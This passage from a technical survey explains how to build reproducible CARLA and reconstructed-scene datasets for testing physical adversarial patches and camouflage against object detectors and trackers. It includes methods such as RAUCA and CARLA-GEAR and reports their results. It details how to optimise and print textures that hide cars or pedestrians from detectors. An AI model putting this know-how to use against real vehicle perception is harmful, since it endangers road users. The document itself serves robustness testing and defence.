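The paper's example file is 67 lines long and sets up a scene in Town10HD, one of CARLA's city maps. One pedestrian walks from y = 170 towards y = 150 at 1.4 metres per second, and another walks the opposite way from y = 150 at 2.0 metres per second. A colour camera, a depth camera and an instance segmentation sensor share a position four metres to the side of the midpoint of the pedestrians' path and 1.6 metres above the map's zero level. Each sensor records 300 frames of 800 by 600 pixels at 30 frames a second, so the three produce 900 images in ten seconds.

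The pedestrians are 20 metres apart and approach each other at 3.4 metres per second. If both set off at once and keep a constant speed, they meet after

$$t=\frac{20}{1.4+2.0}\approx 5.9\ \text{seconds},$$

near frame 176. By then the faster one has walked 11.8 metres, so they meet at y = 161.8, to the right of the camera's centre line.

The camera's field of view determines how much of this walk appears in the images. The file does not set one, so CARLA uses its default of 90 degrees horizontally. An 800-pixel-wide image then has a focal length of 400 pixels, and an object that is X metres to the side of the centre line and Z metres in front of the camera appears in column

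$$u=400+400\,\frac{X}{Z}.$$

For the meeting point, X is 1.76 and Z is 4, which puts the pedestrians in column 576. By the same scaling, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 170 pixels high. At a distance of four metres, the image covers only eight metres of the path, from y = 156 to y = 164. The faster pedestrian enters the image at about frame 90 and leaves at frame 210. The slower one enters at about frame 129 and reaches the far edge as the recording ends. They are in view together for about 81 frames. The street is empty for the first 90 frames, almost a third of the recording.

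A short calculation before rendering can show which of the 300 frames will contain no pedestrians. An attack that hides pedestrians cannot succeed or fail on those frames, so counting them in the score would distort the result.

The file also doesn't specify how the two pedestrians avoid colliding. They walk along the same line in opposite directions, yet Liu and colleagues describe them as walking past each other. Presumably CARLA's pedestrian software steers them apart. If so, what happens near frame 176, where one person briefly hides the other, depends on the simulator as well as the file.

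### Changing the weather block

The paper also gives two alternative weather blocks. A user can replace the sunny block with either, leave the rest of the file unchanged, and record the same walk again.

| Setting | Sunny | Rainy | Foggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Precipitation | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Puddles (precipitation deposits) | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Wind | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Sun's compass direction (azimuth) | 0° | −1° | 0° |
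| Sun's height above the horizon | 10° | 15° | 10° |
| Fog density | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| Distance at which fog starts | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Wetness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The foggy block differs from the sunny one only in its two fog settings. If everything else in the scene repeats exactly, and a detector finds the pedestrians in sunshine but misses them in fog, then the fog caused the misses.

The rainy block changes eight of the nine settings, including the position of the sun. Raising the sun from 10 to 15 degrees shortens a 1.7-metre pedestrian's shadow from 9.6 to 6.3 metres. A drop in detection between the sunny and rainy versions could therefore come from the rain, the clouds, the wet ground or the different angle of the light. Changing cloud and rain together is reasonable, since it seldom rains from a clear sky, but the sun does not need to move. Anyone who wants to measure the effect of rain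 should copy the sun's position from the sunny block.

Changing the weather should alter the colour images but not the pedestrians' shapes or positions, so the pedestrians' masks in frame 150 should match in all three versions. If they do not, something besides the weather has changed. Tree masks can still differ, because CARLA's wind moves the leaves.

### What has to stay fixed

Liu and colleagues include a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, so that the same file produces the same scene each time. The example uses a seed of 30. The seed matters even in this small scene because the file allows any model whose name begins with "walker.pedestrian", and the software has to pick two from its catalogue.

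CARLA's default settings let the computer's speed affect the recording, so a seed alone is not enough to generate the same scene again. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* explains that the server normally runs as fast as it can without waiting for the client. The simulated time between two updates also varies by default, and CARLA's *Configuring the simulation* warns that such runs are not repeatable. With a slow client, images can arrive several frames late or get lost.

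Synchronous mode with a fixed time step solves most of this. The server waits for a signal from the client before each update, and each update advances the scene by the same amount of simulated time, 1/30 of a second in the example. The simulation may take longer to run as a result. The Traffic Manager, which drives CARLA's background cars, needs its own seed. The traffic repeats only if both the Traffic Manager and the world run in synchronous mode, as CARLA (2020) explained when it introduced this option.

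In the example, a one-frame timing error moves the slower pedestrian by 4.7 centimetres, or almost five pixels, and the faster one by nearly seven. That would spoil a pair of matched renders, which should differ only in the pattern on the target object. A detector's confidence could change because the person had moved, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the change to the patch.

The length of the physics step also matters. In a vehicle test in CARLA's documentation, the measured vertical acceleration became stable only when the physics steps were 0.01 seconds or less. At 30 frames per second, each frame lasts about 0.033 seconds, so the physics would need at least four steps per frame. Step length is unlikely to affect two people on a pavement, but it could change how a braking car dips and therefore what its camera records.

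Some variation can remain even when all of these settings are held constant. CARLA's changelog records a fix for sensors that trace rays, whose output had varied between identical runs. Version 0.9.13 changed how some maps load to make CARLA more deterministic. Recent notes in CARLA's *Releases* describe a fix for a fault that gave camera images the wrong frame number, time or camera position. A dataset made before that fix could pair an image with a neighbouring image's label. Graphics cards and drivers may also round numbers differently, which can change pixel values slightly between machines.

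A researcher can check whether these differences are small by rendering the unattacked scene twice and running the victim model on both versions. If the model's confidence in a pedestrian detection varies by 0.03 between two supposedly identical runs, a drop of 0.03 under attack is not evidence that the attack worked.

### Pinning the version

The example file names a town but not a version of CARLA, and the same town can differ between versions. Version 0.10.0, released in December 2024, moved from Unreal Engine 4.26 to 5.5. According to the release notes republished by Ecosyste.ms, it also replaced the lighting and physics systems, remodelled 13 vehicles, and rebuilt Town 10 with new buildings, potholes and speed bumps. Even if the 2022 file ran on this version without changes, the street and lighting around the pedestrians would be different.

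The older version remains in use. According to CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024), the two lines were expected to coexist for the foreseeable future because some maps and functions existed only in the older one. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced additions to the older line, including support for left-hand traffic, a wheelchair for pedestrian models and three new kinds of tree. As of June 2026, CARLA's *Downloads* still listed 0.9.16 as the latest release, alongside nightly builds with newer, less tested changes.

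Small updates can affect a dataset too. CARLA 0.9.16 draws finer masks around leaves and fences, so the labels for a sign behind a fence may change even if the image does not. If a release adds a pedestrian model, seed 30 may pick a different person. Researchers can avoid this by naming an exact model, such as "walker.pedestrian.0041". To keep the masks consistent, they can keep to one version of CARLA, since all versions are available as Docker images, which are packaged copies of a program with the software it depends on. Liu and colleagues' tool also runs in Docker, which lets a user run several simulations at once on different graphics cards.

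CARLA 0.9.16 can also pass its output through Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that restyles video from a text prompt, for example by changing the weather or the buildings. This adds variety easily, but it is a poor fit for attack tests because the model redraws the image after CARLA has rendered it and may repaint the adversarial pattern. An attack might then fail only because the pattern was no longer there.

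The generator's code is public but no longer seems open to outside development. Liu and colleagues published it in 2022 as a proposed addition to CARLA. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech also distribute the CARLA collection tools with their GARD code, in a repository that accepts no outside contributions. Anyone using the tool with a recent version of CARLA will probably have to maintain their own copy.

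### Sharing the file or the images

Liu and colleagues propose that researchers share configuration files instead of large image archives. The 300 colour frames from the example take up 432 megabytes uncompressed, while the file that produces them is a page or two of text. A recipient can also extend the dataset by moving the camera, adding a pedestrian or putting a new pattern on an object and rendering again, which isn't possible with only the finished images.

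However, to regenerate the images, every recipient needs a suitable graphics card and the right version of CARLA, and has to trust that the new images match the originals. Stored images are the same for everybody and remain usable after the simulator changes, as long as somebody keeps hosting them.

GARD's shared evaluations used stored images. DARPA (2021) announced Armory, a test bed for repeatable evaluations of defences. MITRE, IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and Two Six Technologies had helped to build it. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* lists images and videos from CARLA that the software downloads as ready-made files. Liu and colleagues worked under GARD and say that their tools had been used to collect evaluation datasets, so their generator probably produced these sets, although Armory's list does not name a generator.

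Because GARD used stored images, it also did not use the fully rendered attack that Liu and colleagues recommend. Each scene contains a green panel that marks where the patch goes. Armory's *Scenarios* describes how the attacker inserts the pattern into the finished image and adjusts the pattern using stored lighting information. This is close to the DAPRICOT method and takes much less computation than rerunning CARLA at every step of a 1,000-step attack.

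The table shows results for undefended models, using the stronger attack when Armory tested two attacks. The figures come from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* and *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*.

| Test | Size | Score | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level detection, colour | 20 images | Mean average precision | 0.79 | 0.38 |
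| Street-level detection, colour and depth | 20 images | Mean average precision | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Detection from overhead, colour | 20 images | Mean average precision | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Tracking several pedestrians | 20 videos | HOTA, which combines detection and identity | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Tracking one pedestrian | 20 videos | Average overlap with the true box | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Since every image contains the green panel, the score without an attack presumably comes from a scene with a blank panel, which is a better control than APRICOT had. On the street-level colour images, the attack worked largely by creating false objects, which rose from 4 to 43 per image. The share of real objects that disappeared also rose, from 16 to 40 per cent. A weaker attack, Robust DPatch, lowered the score on the same images only from 0.79 to 0.72.

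The colour-and-depth results are harder to apply to the physical world. The attacker could change the colours and also the depth readings, which could shift by up to three metres in the street-level tests. A flat printed sheet cannot make a surface appear three metres nearer, so this part of the test is still a digital attack.

The published results list the version of Armory used and, for the overhead images, the version of the dataset. These records are needed because the datasets have changed. The dataset list gives 30 street-level test images, but the results table gives 20. The original Armory is now reserved for GARD participants, and Two Six directs everyone else to a successor, armory-library. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, the original's code had no changes in the year before the site last checked it.

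The safest choice is to publish the configuration file and version number along with a small set of stored frames. Others can then check that their copy of the scene matches the frames before they extend it.

### How many scenes a large dataset contains

Once a scene exists, generating another thousand frames takes almost no effort, so the number of images in a dataset is a poor measure of its variety. The example produces 2,700 images if a researcher records all three kinds of weather with all three sensors, but they all show the same stretch of street and the same two pedestrians from one camera position.

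AttackScenes has 20 scenes, each with 18 cameras and three light levels, and contains one image for each combination, or 1,080 in total. Because each camera records each light level, a researcher can compare bright and dim images of the same object from the same position, or compare 18 views in the same light. The images don't show whether a patch that works from two neighbouring cameras would also work halfway between them.

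The DCI dataset contains separate images, which show how an attack performs across many different situations, and continuous sequences, which show how long it lasts as the view changes. Duration matters because a detector that misses a car for one frame may do no harm, while one that misses it for two seconds might do harm. The drawback of sequences is that neighbouring frames are almost identical. In Liu and colleagues' example, the slower pedestrian moves less than five pixels between frames.

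Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of repetition. If a dataset has n images, with m from each scene, then for estimating an average it is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. Here ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same scene, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. AttackScenes has 54 images per scene. If ρ were 0.5, its 1,080 images would be worth about 39 independent ones, and if ρ were 0.1, about 171. More cameras would hardly help in the first case, because 20 scenes can never be worth more than 20/ρ images, which is 40. Comparisons within a scene, such as bright against dim, can be more precise than this suggests, since anything peculiar to the scene affects both sides.

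A simulator can produce many frames from only a few scenes. In *Impacts of Synthetically Generated Data on Trackformer-based Multi-Object Tracking*, a study without any attacks, Lee, Harper and colleagues used another simulator to vary one condition at a time. They filmed 12 short traffic scenarios from ten distances, between 25 and 1,000 metres, and obtained about 100,000 frames. Two further sets of about 50,000 frames varied the speed of the camera and the timing of sudden changes between daylight and dusk. All of these frames show the same 12 scenarios, in two locations, with two vehicle models, a black sedan and a white van.

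Lee and colleagues chose two distinctive vehicles so that differences in the results would come from the conditions and not from a car that was hard to follow. This works well for comparing conditions. The tracker's identity score fell from 0.78 on the original scenes to 0.37 on the set with varied distances, but was 0.79 when the light changed. They conclude that lighting changes have little effect on tracking. Their evidence supports this for a black sedan and a white van, but a grey car at dusk might be much harder to follow, and more frames of the same two vehicles would not show whether it is.

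The same problem affects tests of attacks. If an attacker computes a patch on frame 176 and tests it on frame 177, the test image is almost a copy of the training image, and the patch will probably look more general than it is. Liu and colleagues saw a patch overfit to a single video in this way. Researchers should therefore test on whole scenes, object models and, if possible, maps that the attacker has not used. They should also report how many of each the dataset contains, alongside the number of images. DAPRICOT's 1,215 images, for example, come from 15 scenes, each with three panel shapes at three distances, three heights and three camera angles.

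## Putting the attack into the scene

Once a scene renders the same way every time, a researcher can add the attack to it. Liu and colleagues show three ways to do this with images of one CARLA street. The methods differ in how much of the scene's lighting and geometry affects the attack pattern before the victim model receives the image.

### Pasting, colour correction and rendering

The simplest method is digital insertion, which overwrites part of the finished image with the patch. The software can scale, rotate or slant the patch first, but the scene's light has no effect on the pattern, so a white pixel keeps its value of 255 even in deep shade. The patch also covers any pedestrian walking in front of that spot, unless the software has a mask of the pixels to leave unchanged.

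Threet, Busho and colleagues (2021) introduced DAPRICOT, short for Dynamic APRICOT, in *Physical Adversarial Attacks in Simulated Environments*. Before the image is recorded, a flat green panel is placed in the scene to mark where the patch will go. The software finds the panel in the recorded image and compares its colour there with its true colour. It then applies the same change to the patch, fits the patch to the panel's outline and overwrites the green pixels. For example, if the panel has a green value of 200 in the design file and 80 in the image, shade has reduced it to 40 per cent, so a green value of 150 in the patch becomes 60.

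A pure green panel reflects almost no red or blue, so it is hard to tell from its colour alone how an orange sunset would change a red pattern. Armory's copy of the dataset therefore needs the lighting data stored with each image. Liu and colleagues also note that the edges and colours of a DAPRICOT patch can still look wrong, and that the method cannot wrap a pattern around a three-dimensional object.

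In the third method, the green panel only marks where the pattern will go. The simulator replaces the panel's surface texture with the pattern and renders the scene again, so the pattern goes through the same lighting calculation as the wall behind it. CARLA can swap textures during a simulation. Liu and colleagues used this to cover a Tesla Model 3 with an adversarial texture, and the detector labelled the car an orange.

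| | Pasted onto the image | DAPRICOT | Rendered texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | None | Overall shade matches, but one correction for the whole patch loses a shadow's edge | Falls across the pattern as on any surface |
| Angle | Correct only if the software slants the patch | Follows the outline of a flat panel | Follows flat and curved surfaces |
| Occlusion | Needs a separate mask | The visible green pixels can serve as the mask | The renderer works out what is in front |
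| Reflection | None | A puddle still reflects the green panel | Gloss and mirror images, as far as the game engine models them |

Liu and colleagues make this comparison by eye and leave a large study of the attacks' effectiveness to future research. REAP provides better evidence that insertion affects the score, because attacks there succeeded more often without the relighting step.

A fair comparison of insertion methods also has to use the same attack each time. In Armory's baseline tests on DAPRICOT, masked PGD (projected gradient descent confined to the patch area) made Faster R-CNN report the attacker's chosen object 99 per cent of the time. Robust DPatch succeeded 56 per cent of the time with the same detector and kind of panel. A researcher who pasted one attack and rendered the other could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the rendering.

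### Averaging over views

A pattern in a scene has to work from more than one camera position. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[L\big(f(A(o,p;s)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here s is the camera's position and direction, and o is the resulting view. The function A projects the patch p from its place in the scene onto that view. The victim model f, the loss L and the correct label y are the same as in the standard digital attack, and the attacker looks for the patch with the highest average loss over all the views. This is expectation over transformation (EOT), the method used to make the APRICOT patches, but with random camera positions instead of random placements on flat photographs. In a simulator, s can also include the height of the sun or the density of the fog.

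Suppose an attacker wants to hide a car and has three candidate patterns. The table gives a detector's confidence in the car from three positions.

| Camera position | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Side | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Rear | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

An attacker who tests only the front view might choose A, which fails from the other two positions. B has a better average than A and, at a threshold of 0.5, hides the car from all three positions. C has the best average but fails to hide the car from behind. A good average does not guarantee success from every view, so a dataset should include separate results for each position.

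Real attacks have too many possible views to average over all of them, so at each step the attacker draws a small random sample, computes the gradient for each view and moves the pattern in the average direction. The sample has to be varied enough to avoid overfitting. Liu and colleagues' patch overfit when they computed it from a single video, worked better with five videos, and worked best with ten.

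The range of views matters as well. Wu, Yang and colleagues used three-dimensional face models to test patches designed to make a face recognition system mistake one person for another. Against an undefended system, every attack succeeded at least 89 per cent of the time. When the system combined several views from a randomly moving camera, the success rate of MIM, a relative of PGD, fell to about 4 per cent. An attack that averaged over three-dimensional viewpoints still succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, so testing only against MIM would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

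*Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* (Wiyatno, 2019) compared scene variables to find which are worth randomising, since each affects both the attack's strength and the time needed to compute it. Textures optimised in those simulated scenes also confused tracking systems on real cameras and robots.

### Rendering without gradients

EOT needs a gradient for every view, and a game engine does not provide one. If T is the texture and I the rendered image, the chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

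$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial T}.$$

The first factor comes from a backward pass through the victim model, as in a digital attack. The second factor is the rate at which each image pixel changes with each value in the texture. Unreal Engine renders the image but does not compute this rate.

An attacker could estimate the missing factor by changing one texture value at a time and rendering again, but this would take too long to be practical. *CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that generates attack datasets in CARLA with billboard patches of 150 by 300 pixels, which have 135,000 values at three colours per pixel. The tool takes about eight minutes to produce 50 images, so at that speed a single optimisation step for one view would take 15 days. At 30 renders a second, it would still take 75 minutes.

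One solution is to compute the attack in a separate, differentiable renderer. Neural Renderer, from 2018, takes a mesh, a texture and a camera position, and returns both an image and the gradient. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RAUCA* that it uses its own light source, so the car it draws does not match the street around it. A simpler method works for a flat billboard. CARLA-GEAR records the positions of the camera and the billboard, draws the patch onto stored images with a perspective transform, and takes the gradient through that transform. CARLA renders only the finished patch, for the test, so the patch is optimised with an approximate insertion but tested with a more realistic one.

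Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate the renderer. CAMOU, a 2019 attack that Zhou and colleagues describe, uses a network that imitates rendering and detection together, and optimises the car's texture through that network. The search may find a texture that fools only the imitation. Rendering the final texture in the real simulator reveals this failure, but does not find the attack that a better imitation might have found.

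The attacker can also work without gradients. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020) used a genetic algorithm in CARLA. This kind of algorithm renders a set of patterns, keeps those that hide the car best, mixes and randomly alters them, and repeats. It works with any simulator and any victim that returns a score, but every candidate needs at least one render. Their attack repeats a single small pattern over the whole car, so there are far fewer values to search. Each render gives the attacker much less information than a gradient would, so a failed genetic search is especially weak evidence that the victim is robust.

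### How RAUCA computes a camouflage

RAUCA uses a differentiable renderer and a learned network to compute an adversarial texture for a car. It represents the texture as a UV map, a flat image in which every point corresponds to a point on the car's surface. This keeps the texture in the same place on the car during optimisation and testing, whereas some earlier attacks repeated a square pattern over the car that could land differently in each.

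The inputs for each step are a CARLA picture of a white Audi e-tron, a mask of the car's pixels, the camera's position, the car's mesh and the current texture. Neural Renderer draws the textured car from the same position. A second network, the environment feature extractor, takes the picture of the white car and returns two maps, E₁ and E₂, which describe how the surroundings light it. The software combines them pixel by pixel:

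$$X_{\text{lit}}=E_1\odot X_{\text{textured}}+E_2 .$$

REAP's relighting has the same form but uses one pair of numbers for a whole sign. RAUCA uses a pair for every pixel, so it can darken the shaded door and leave the roof bright. The software then puts the car back on its CARLA background and runs YOLOv3 on the result.

For each box that YOLOv3 proposes, RAUCA multiplies the box's overlap with the true box, the confidence that the object is a car and the confidence that the box contains any object. If the highest product is h, the loss is −log(1 − h). An overlap of 0.8 and two confidences of 0.9 give h = 0.648 and a loss of 1.04. If a new texture lowers h to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.22. The attacker minimises this loss, along with a small penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. A box elsewhere in the street scores zero, so removing it does not lower the loss.

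The environment network must be trained before the attack starts. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 69,120 CARLA images of the car in nine plain colours, covering 16 weather conditions, 30 places and 16 camera positions. When they tested it on 64 colours, the average pixel error on the car ranged from 5.2 to 6.5 depending on distance, presumably on the 255-level scale. The reference images came from CARLA, so the test shows that the network imitates CARLA well, but not that it imitates real daylight.

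The 16 weather conditions combine four heights of the sun (−90, −30, 30 and 90 degrees) with four fog densities (0, 25, 50 and 90). The sun is below the horizon in half of them, and a quarter have very dense fog. Zhou and colleagues chose conditions much harsher than ordinary driving so that the camouflage would cope with anything milder.

They also tested how much the renderer and the weather each contributed. The table shows YOLOv3's average precision (AP), which counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. A lower AP means a stronger attack.

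| Images used to compute the camouflage | Neural Renderer alone | With the environment network |
|---|---|---|
| One weather condition | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Sixteen weather conditions | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Training images with varied weather improved the attack only when the renderer could reproduce that weather on the car. Neural Renderer alone produced a car in bright, even light against a foggy or dark street, and the extra images made the attack slightly worse. Researchers who add weather to an attack's training images should therefore check that it also changes how the attacked object looks.

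### RAUCA's results in CARLA and on model cars

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues rendered each camouflage in new places in CARLA, producing 7,593 images per design. ACTIVE is a strong earlier attack from 2023. Zhou's team computed RAUCA's camouflage against YOLOv3 and then tried it on other detectors.

| Detector | Normal car | Random texture | ACTIVE | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.700 | 0.623 | 0.439 | 0.304 |
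| YOLOX | 0.899 | 0.812 | 0.625 | 0.611 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.780 | 0.581 | 0.384 | 0.285 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.761 | 0.652 | 0.496 | 0.406 |

The random texture is a useful control because strange paint alone makes a car harder to recognise. It accounts for 0.199 of RAUCA's total drop of 0.495 on Deformable DETR, or about 40 per cent, but only a fifth of the drop on YOLOv3. DAS, an older attack that paints only part of the car, was less effective than random paint on all six detectors in the full test.

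Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in 16 weather conditions that they had not used to compute the camouflage, including a rainy night and a dust storm. YOLOv3's score fell from 0.814 for a normal car to 0.369 for the camouflaged one. They conclude that the camouflage works even better in unfamiliar weather, but the new conditions were easier for the detector, which had scored 0.700 on the normal car in the original conditions.

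They then printed RAUCA's camouflage and four earlier ones, stuck them on 1:12 scale models of the Audi and left a sixth model plain. They photographed each model 432 times at noon, in the afternoon and at night, on an asphalt road and in an open square. They took another 120 photographs of each model in fog from a smoke machine. Averaged over the four conditions, YOLOv3 scored 0.770 on the plain model, 0.231 on the one with ACTIVE's camouflage and 0.195 on the one with RAUCA's. RAUCA's clearest advantage over ACTIVE came at night, when YOLOv3 scored 0.137 on RAUCA's model and 0.242 on ACTIVE's. The two were level at noon, and ACTIVE did slightly better in the smoke.

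These trials show that the texture keeps much of its effect after printing, at least against the detector it targets. However, they included no model car with a random texture, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from unusual paint. The photographs were also taken from very close. Zhou and colleagues give camera distances of 5, 10 and 15 centimetres, equivalent to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 metres from a full-sized car, compared with 5 to 20 metres in CARLA. They suspect that their choice of camera positions explains why most of the camouflages worked better in the physical trial than in simulation.

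### Fixed patches and recomputed patches

Armory divides its attack datasets into "preloaded" sets, which contain finished attacks, and "green-screen" sets, which have an empty panel for a new attack. APRICOT and ImageNet-Patch both use fixed patches, so a new model can look robust only because the patches weren't designed for it.

In the RAUCA results, for example, the camouflage reduced YOLOv3's score by 57 per cent and YOLOX's by only 32 per cent. YOLOX may be the more robust detector, but using those images as a benchmark wouldn't show that, because the attackers computed the camouflage with YOLOv3's gradients and never used YOLOX's. A camouflage made for YOLOX might reduce its score just as much.

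When an old patch succeeds, by contrast, it is good evidence that the model is vulnerable. Deformable DETR lost 63 per cent of its score to the same camouflage, although the attackers had not used its gradients either. Still, a fixed set cannot show that a model is safe. Pintor and colleagues designed ImageNet-Patch with this limit in mind, and offer it as a fast, approximate test.

CARLA-GEAR recomputes the patch for each victim. It covers semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel), object detection in two and three dimensions, and depth estimation. Its published datasets contain nine billboard situations, three of them with two billboards, and one with a patch on the back of a truck. For each situation, the procedure runs as follows:

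1. CARLA renders 100 training images and 50 validation images with no patch on the surface. The camera's position and the surrounding traffic vary at random within set limits.
2. The attacker uses the training images to compute a patch against one particular network.
3. CARLA renders that patch on the billboard or truck in 50 test images.
4. With the same seed, CARLA renders the 50 scenes again with a random patch, and again with no patch.
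5. For the next network, the attacker computes a new patch, and CARLA renders it in the same 50 scenes.

Steps 3 and 4 produce matched renders, so a researcher can calculate the attack gain against both a blank surface and a random pattern. The random pattern also shows how much any bright billboard would reduce a model's performance. Repeating the scenes for every network tests each model on the same streets, with a patch made for that model.

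The controls don't help if the score is insensitive to the attack. In six of the ten situations, the patches had little effect on the score of DDRNet, a segmentation network. For object detection, Nesti and colleagues found that mean average precision hardly changed even where the patch visibly worked. That score pools all the objects in all the images, and a billboard may affect only a few of them. Nesti and colleagues call for better measures, and counting failures among the objects near the patch would be a reasonable start.

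Two choices also limit what the results cover. CARLA's images differ from the street photographs used to train the networks, so the researchers adjusted the internal normalisation of DDRNet and two other networks using 100 CARLA images. The results for these networks apply to the adjusted versions. The published datasets use only clear noon weather. Nesti and colleagues chose it after finding that five mild weather settings made little difference to the attacks, but they did not test night, fog or heavy rain, where RAUCA's designers found that preparing an attack for such conditions mattered.

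Recomputing the patch for the network is still not enough if a defence runs in front of it. CARLA-GEAR's patches target the undefended network, and Nesti and colleagues left out attacks that take the defence into account. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on face recognition, with the attacker trying to avoid being recognised. MIM succeeded only 6.9 per cent of the time against PatchZero, a defence that locates a patch and blanks it out. An attack designed to get past PatchZero succeeded 88.9 per cent of the time.

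Wu, Yang and colleagues also show that researchers can use a generator to test new patches as well as its original ones. They used CARLA-GEAR to build 360 billboard scenes and computed new patches for Mask R-CNN, a detector outside the original study. The patches lowered its mean average precision from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2, depending on the attack. A fixed set of images would have limited them to patches made for other networks.

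### Checking the insertion for faults

Even a fully rendered patch can fool a model, or fail to, for reasons unrelated to the attack. Researchers can catch most of these faults by first rendering a few simple test patterns.

Visible seams appear where a pasted patch has an unnaturally sharp edge, or where two pieces of a UV map meet on a car door. A detector may react to the edge, and a defence that looks for sharp detail may find the patch by its edge alone. One test is to insert the object's original texture by the same method as the attack. The image and the detector's output should stay the same, apart from small variation between repeated renders. On a curved object, a texture of numbered squares also shows where pieces fail to line up.

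How much a patch blurs depends on its distance from the camera. CARLA-GEAR's billboard patch measures 3.7 by 7.4 metres, so each of its pixels is about 2.5 centimetres wide. Through a camera like the one in Liu and colleagues' two-pedestrian scene, one patch pixel fills one image pixel at about ten metres. Nearer than that, the renderer interpolates between the patch's pixels, and further away it averages several together. Game engines also save memory by showing a coarse copy of a texture until the detailed one has loaded. A patch of fine black and white stripes can reveal both problems. If nothing in the scene moves but the stripes are sharper in the tenth frame than in the first, the texture was still loading. If the detector's output changes when the patch file has twice as many pixels, the original file was too coarse for that distance.

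Tone mapping, the step in which the renderer compresses a wide range of brightness into values from 0 to 255, can flatten the contrast of a pattern in bright sun. A strip of known greys on the target surface shows how the renderer changes each level. With automatic exposure, a large white patch may make the simulated camera darken the whole picture, and the detector might then miss a pedestrian across the street because the image is too dark. Subtracting one matched render from the other can reveal this change, since the difference outside the patch should be close to zero except in reflections. If it isn't, the exposure should be fixed by hand and both images rendered again.

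A simulator can also display colours that no printer can produce, such as a pure, glowing blue. Testers can check whether an attack relies on them by printing a chart of colour squares on the intended printer and photographing it beside a reference card in even light. The photograph shows which colours the printer can produce. Testers then replace every colour in the patch with the nearest printable one, render the scene again and compare the attack's gain before and after. If the gain falls from 30 points to 5, most of the simulated success depended on colours the printer can't produce.

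## Testing attacks in scenes reconstructed from real captures

CARLA's streets are invented, so if a road authority wants to know whether a sticker on a particular stop sign would fool a passing car, someone has to model that junction by hand. Reconstruction avoids most of this work. Researchers photograph the place from many positions, use software to build a three-dimensional scene from the photographs, and add the attack to that scene. Yuan and Zhang argue that this combines the strengths of photographic datasets and simulators, because the place is real and the camera can still move.

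### From photographs to coloured blobs

The main technique is 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large set of soft, coloured blobs. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, set out the steps. The software first finds the same details in several photographs, such as the corner of a window, and works out from them where each camera stood and where the details lie in space. This gives a sparse cloud of points, and each point becomes a blob of the form

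$$g(\mathbf{x})=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)^{T}\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)\Big).$$

Here μ is the blob's centre, and Σ sets its size, stretch and direction. The value of g is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 further out. Each blob also has an opacity and a colour.

The renderer makes an image by flattening every blob onto the image plane and blending them at each pixel from front to back. Suppose the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and a red value of 200, the next has an opacity of 0.5 and a red value of 100, and an opaque wall behind them has a red value of 50. The first blob contributes 0.6 × 200 = 120 and lets 40 per cent of the light behind it through. The second contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 and lets half the light through, so the wall contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 50 = 10 and the pixel's red value is 150.

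The software renders the scene from each original camera position, compares the result with the photograph and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, it can render the scene from positions where no camera stood. Every step has a gradient, so an attacker can also compute how the victim model's loss depends on the colour of each blob. CARLA does not allow this. An older technique, the neural radiance field (NeRF), stores the scene in a neural network instead. Lou and colleagues consider it too slow for attacks that need thousands of renders, and think it uses too much memory.

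The quality of a reconstruction depends on the photographs used to build it. When Lou and colleagues tried to recover a whole outdoor scene together with its materials, the edges, which few photographs covered, had the wrong shapes and stray blobs floating in the air. The basic method also stores the light from the day of capture in the blobs' colours and has no controls for the sun or fog. A researcher who moves from CARLA to a reconstruction therefore gets a real street but can no longer change the weather.

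### How AdvScene attaches a patch

In their AdvScene method, Yuan and Zhang first reconstruct the clean scene. They then compute a patch on one picture, the anchor view, using an ordinary two-dimensional attack. After that, the patch stays fixed, as a printed one would. The software embeds it in the reconstruction, renders the scene from other positions and runs the victim model on the rendered images.

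Embedding is the difficult step because only one picture shows the object with the patch on it, and many arrangements of blobs would reproduce that picture. For example, a small pattern floating halfway between the camera and the sign would look correct from the anchor view but wrong from anywhere else.

Yuan and Zhang therefore use two groups of blobs. The sign's existing blobs stay where they are, and only their colour and opacity may change. The existing blobs are too coarse for a detailed pattern, so the software adds a dense layer of new ones. To place this layer, it fits a plane to the nearest depth values inside the patch area and puts each new blob where a line from the anchor camera through a patch pixel meets the plane. Thin objects such as road signs need this step because a small depth error could put part of the pattern on the wall behind the sign.

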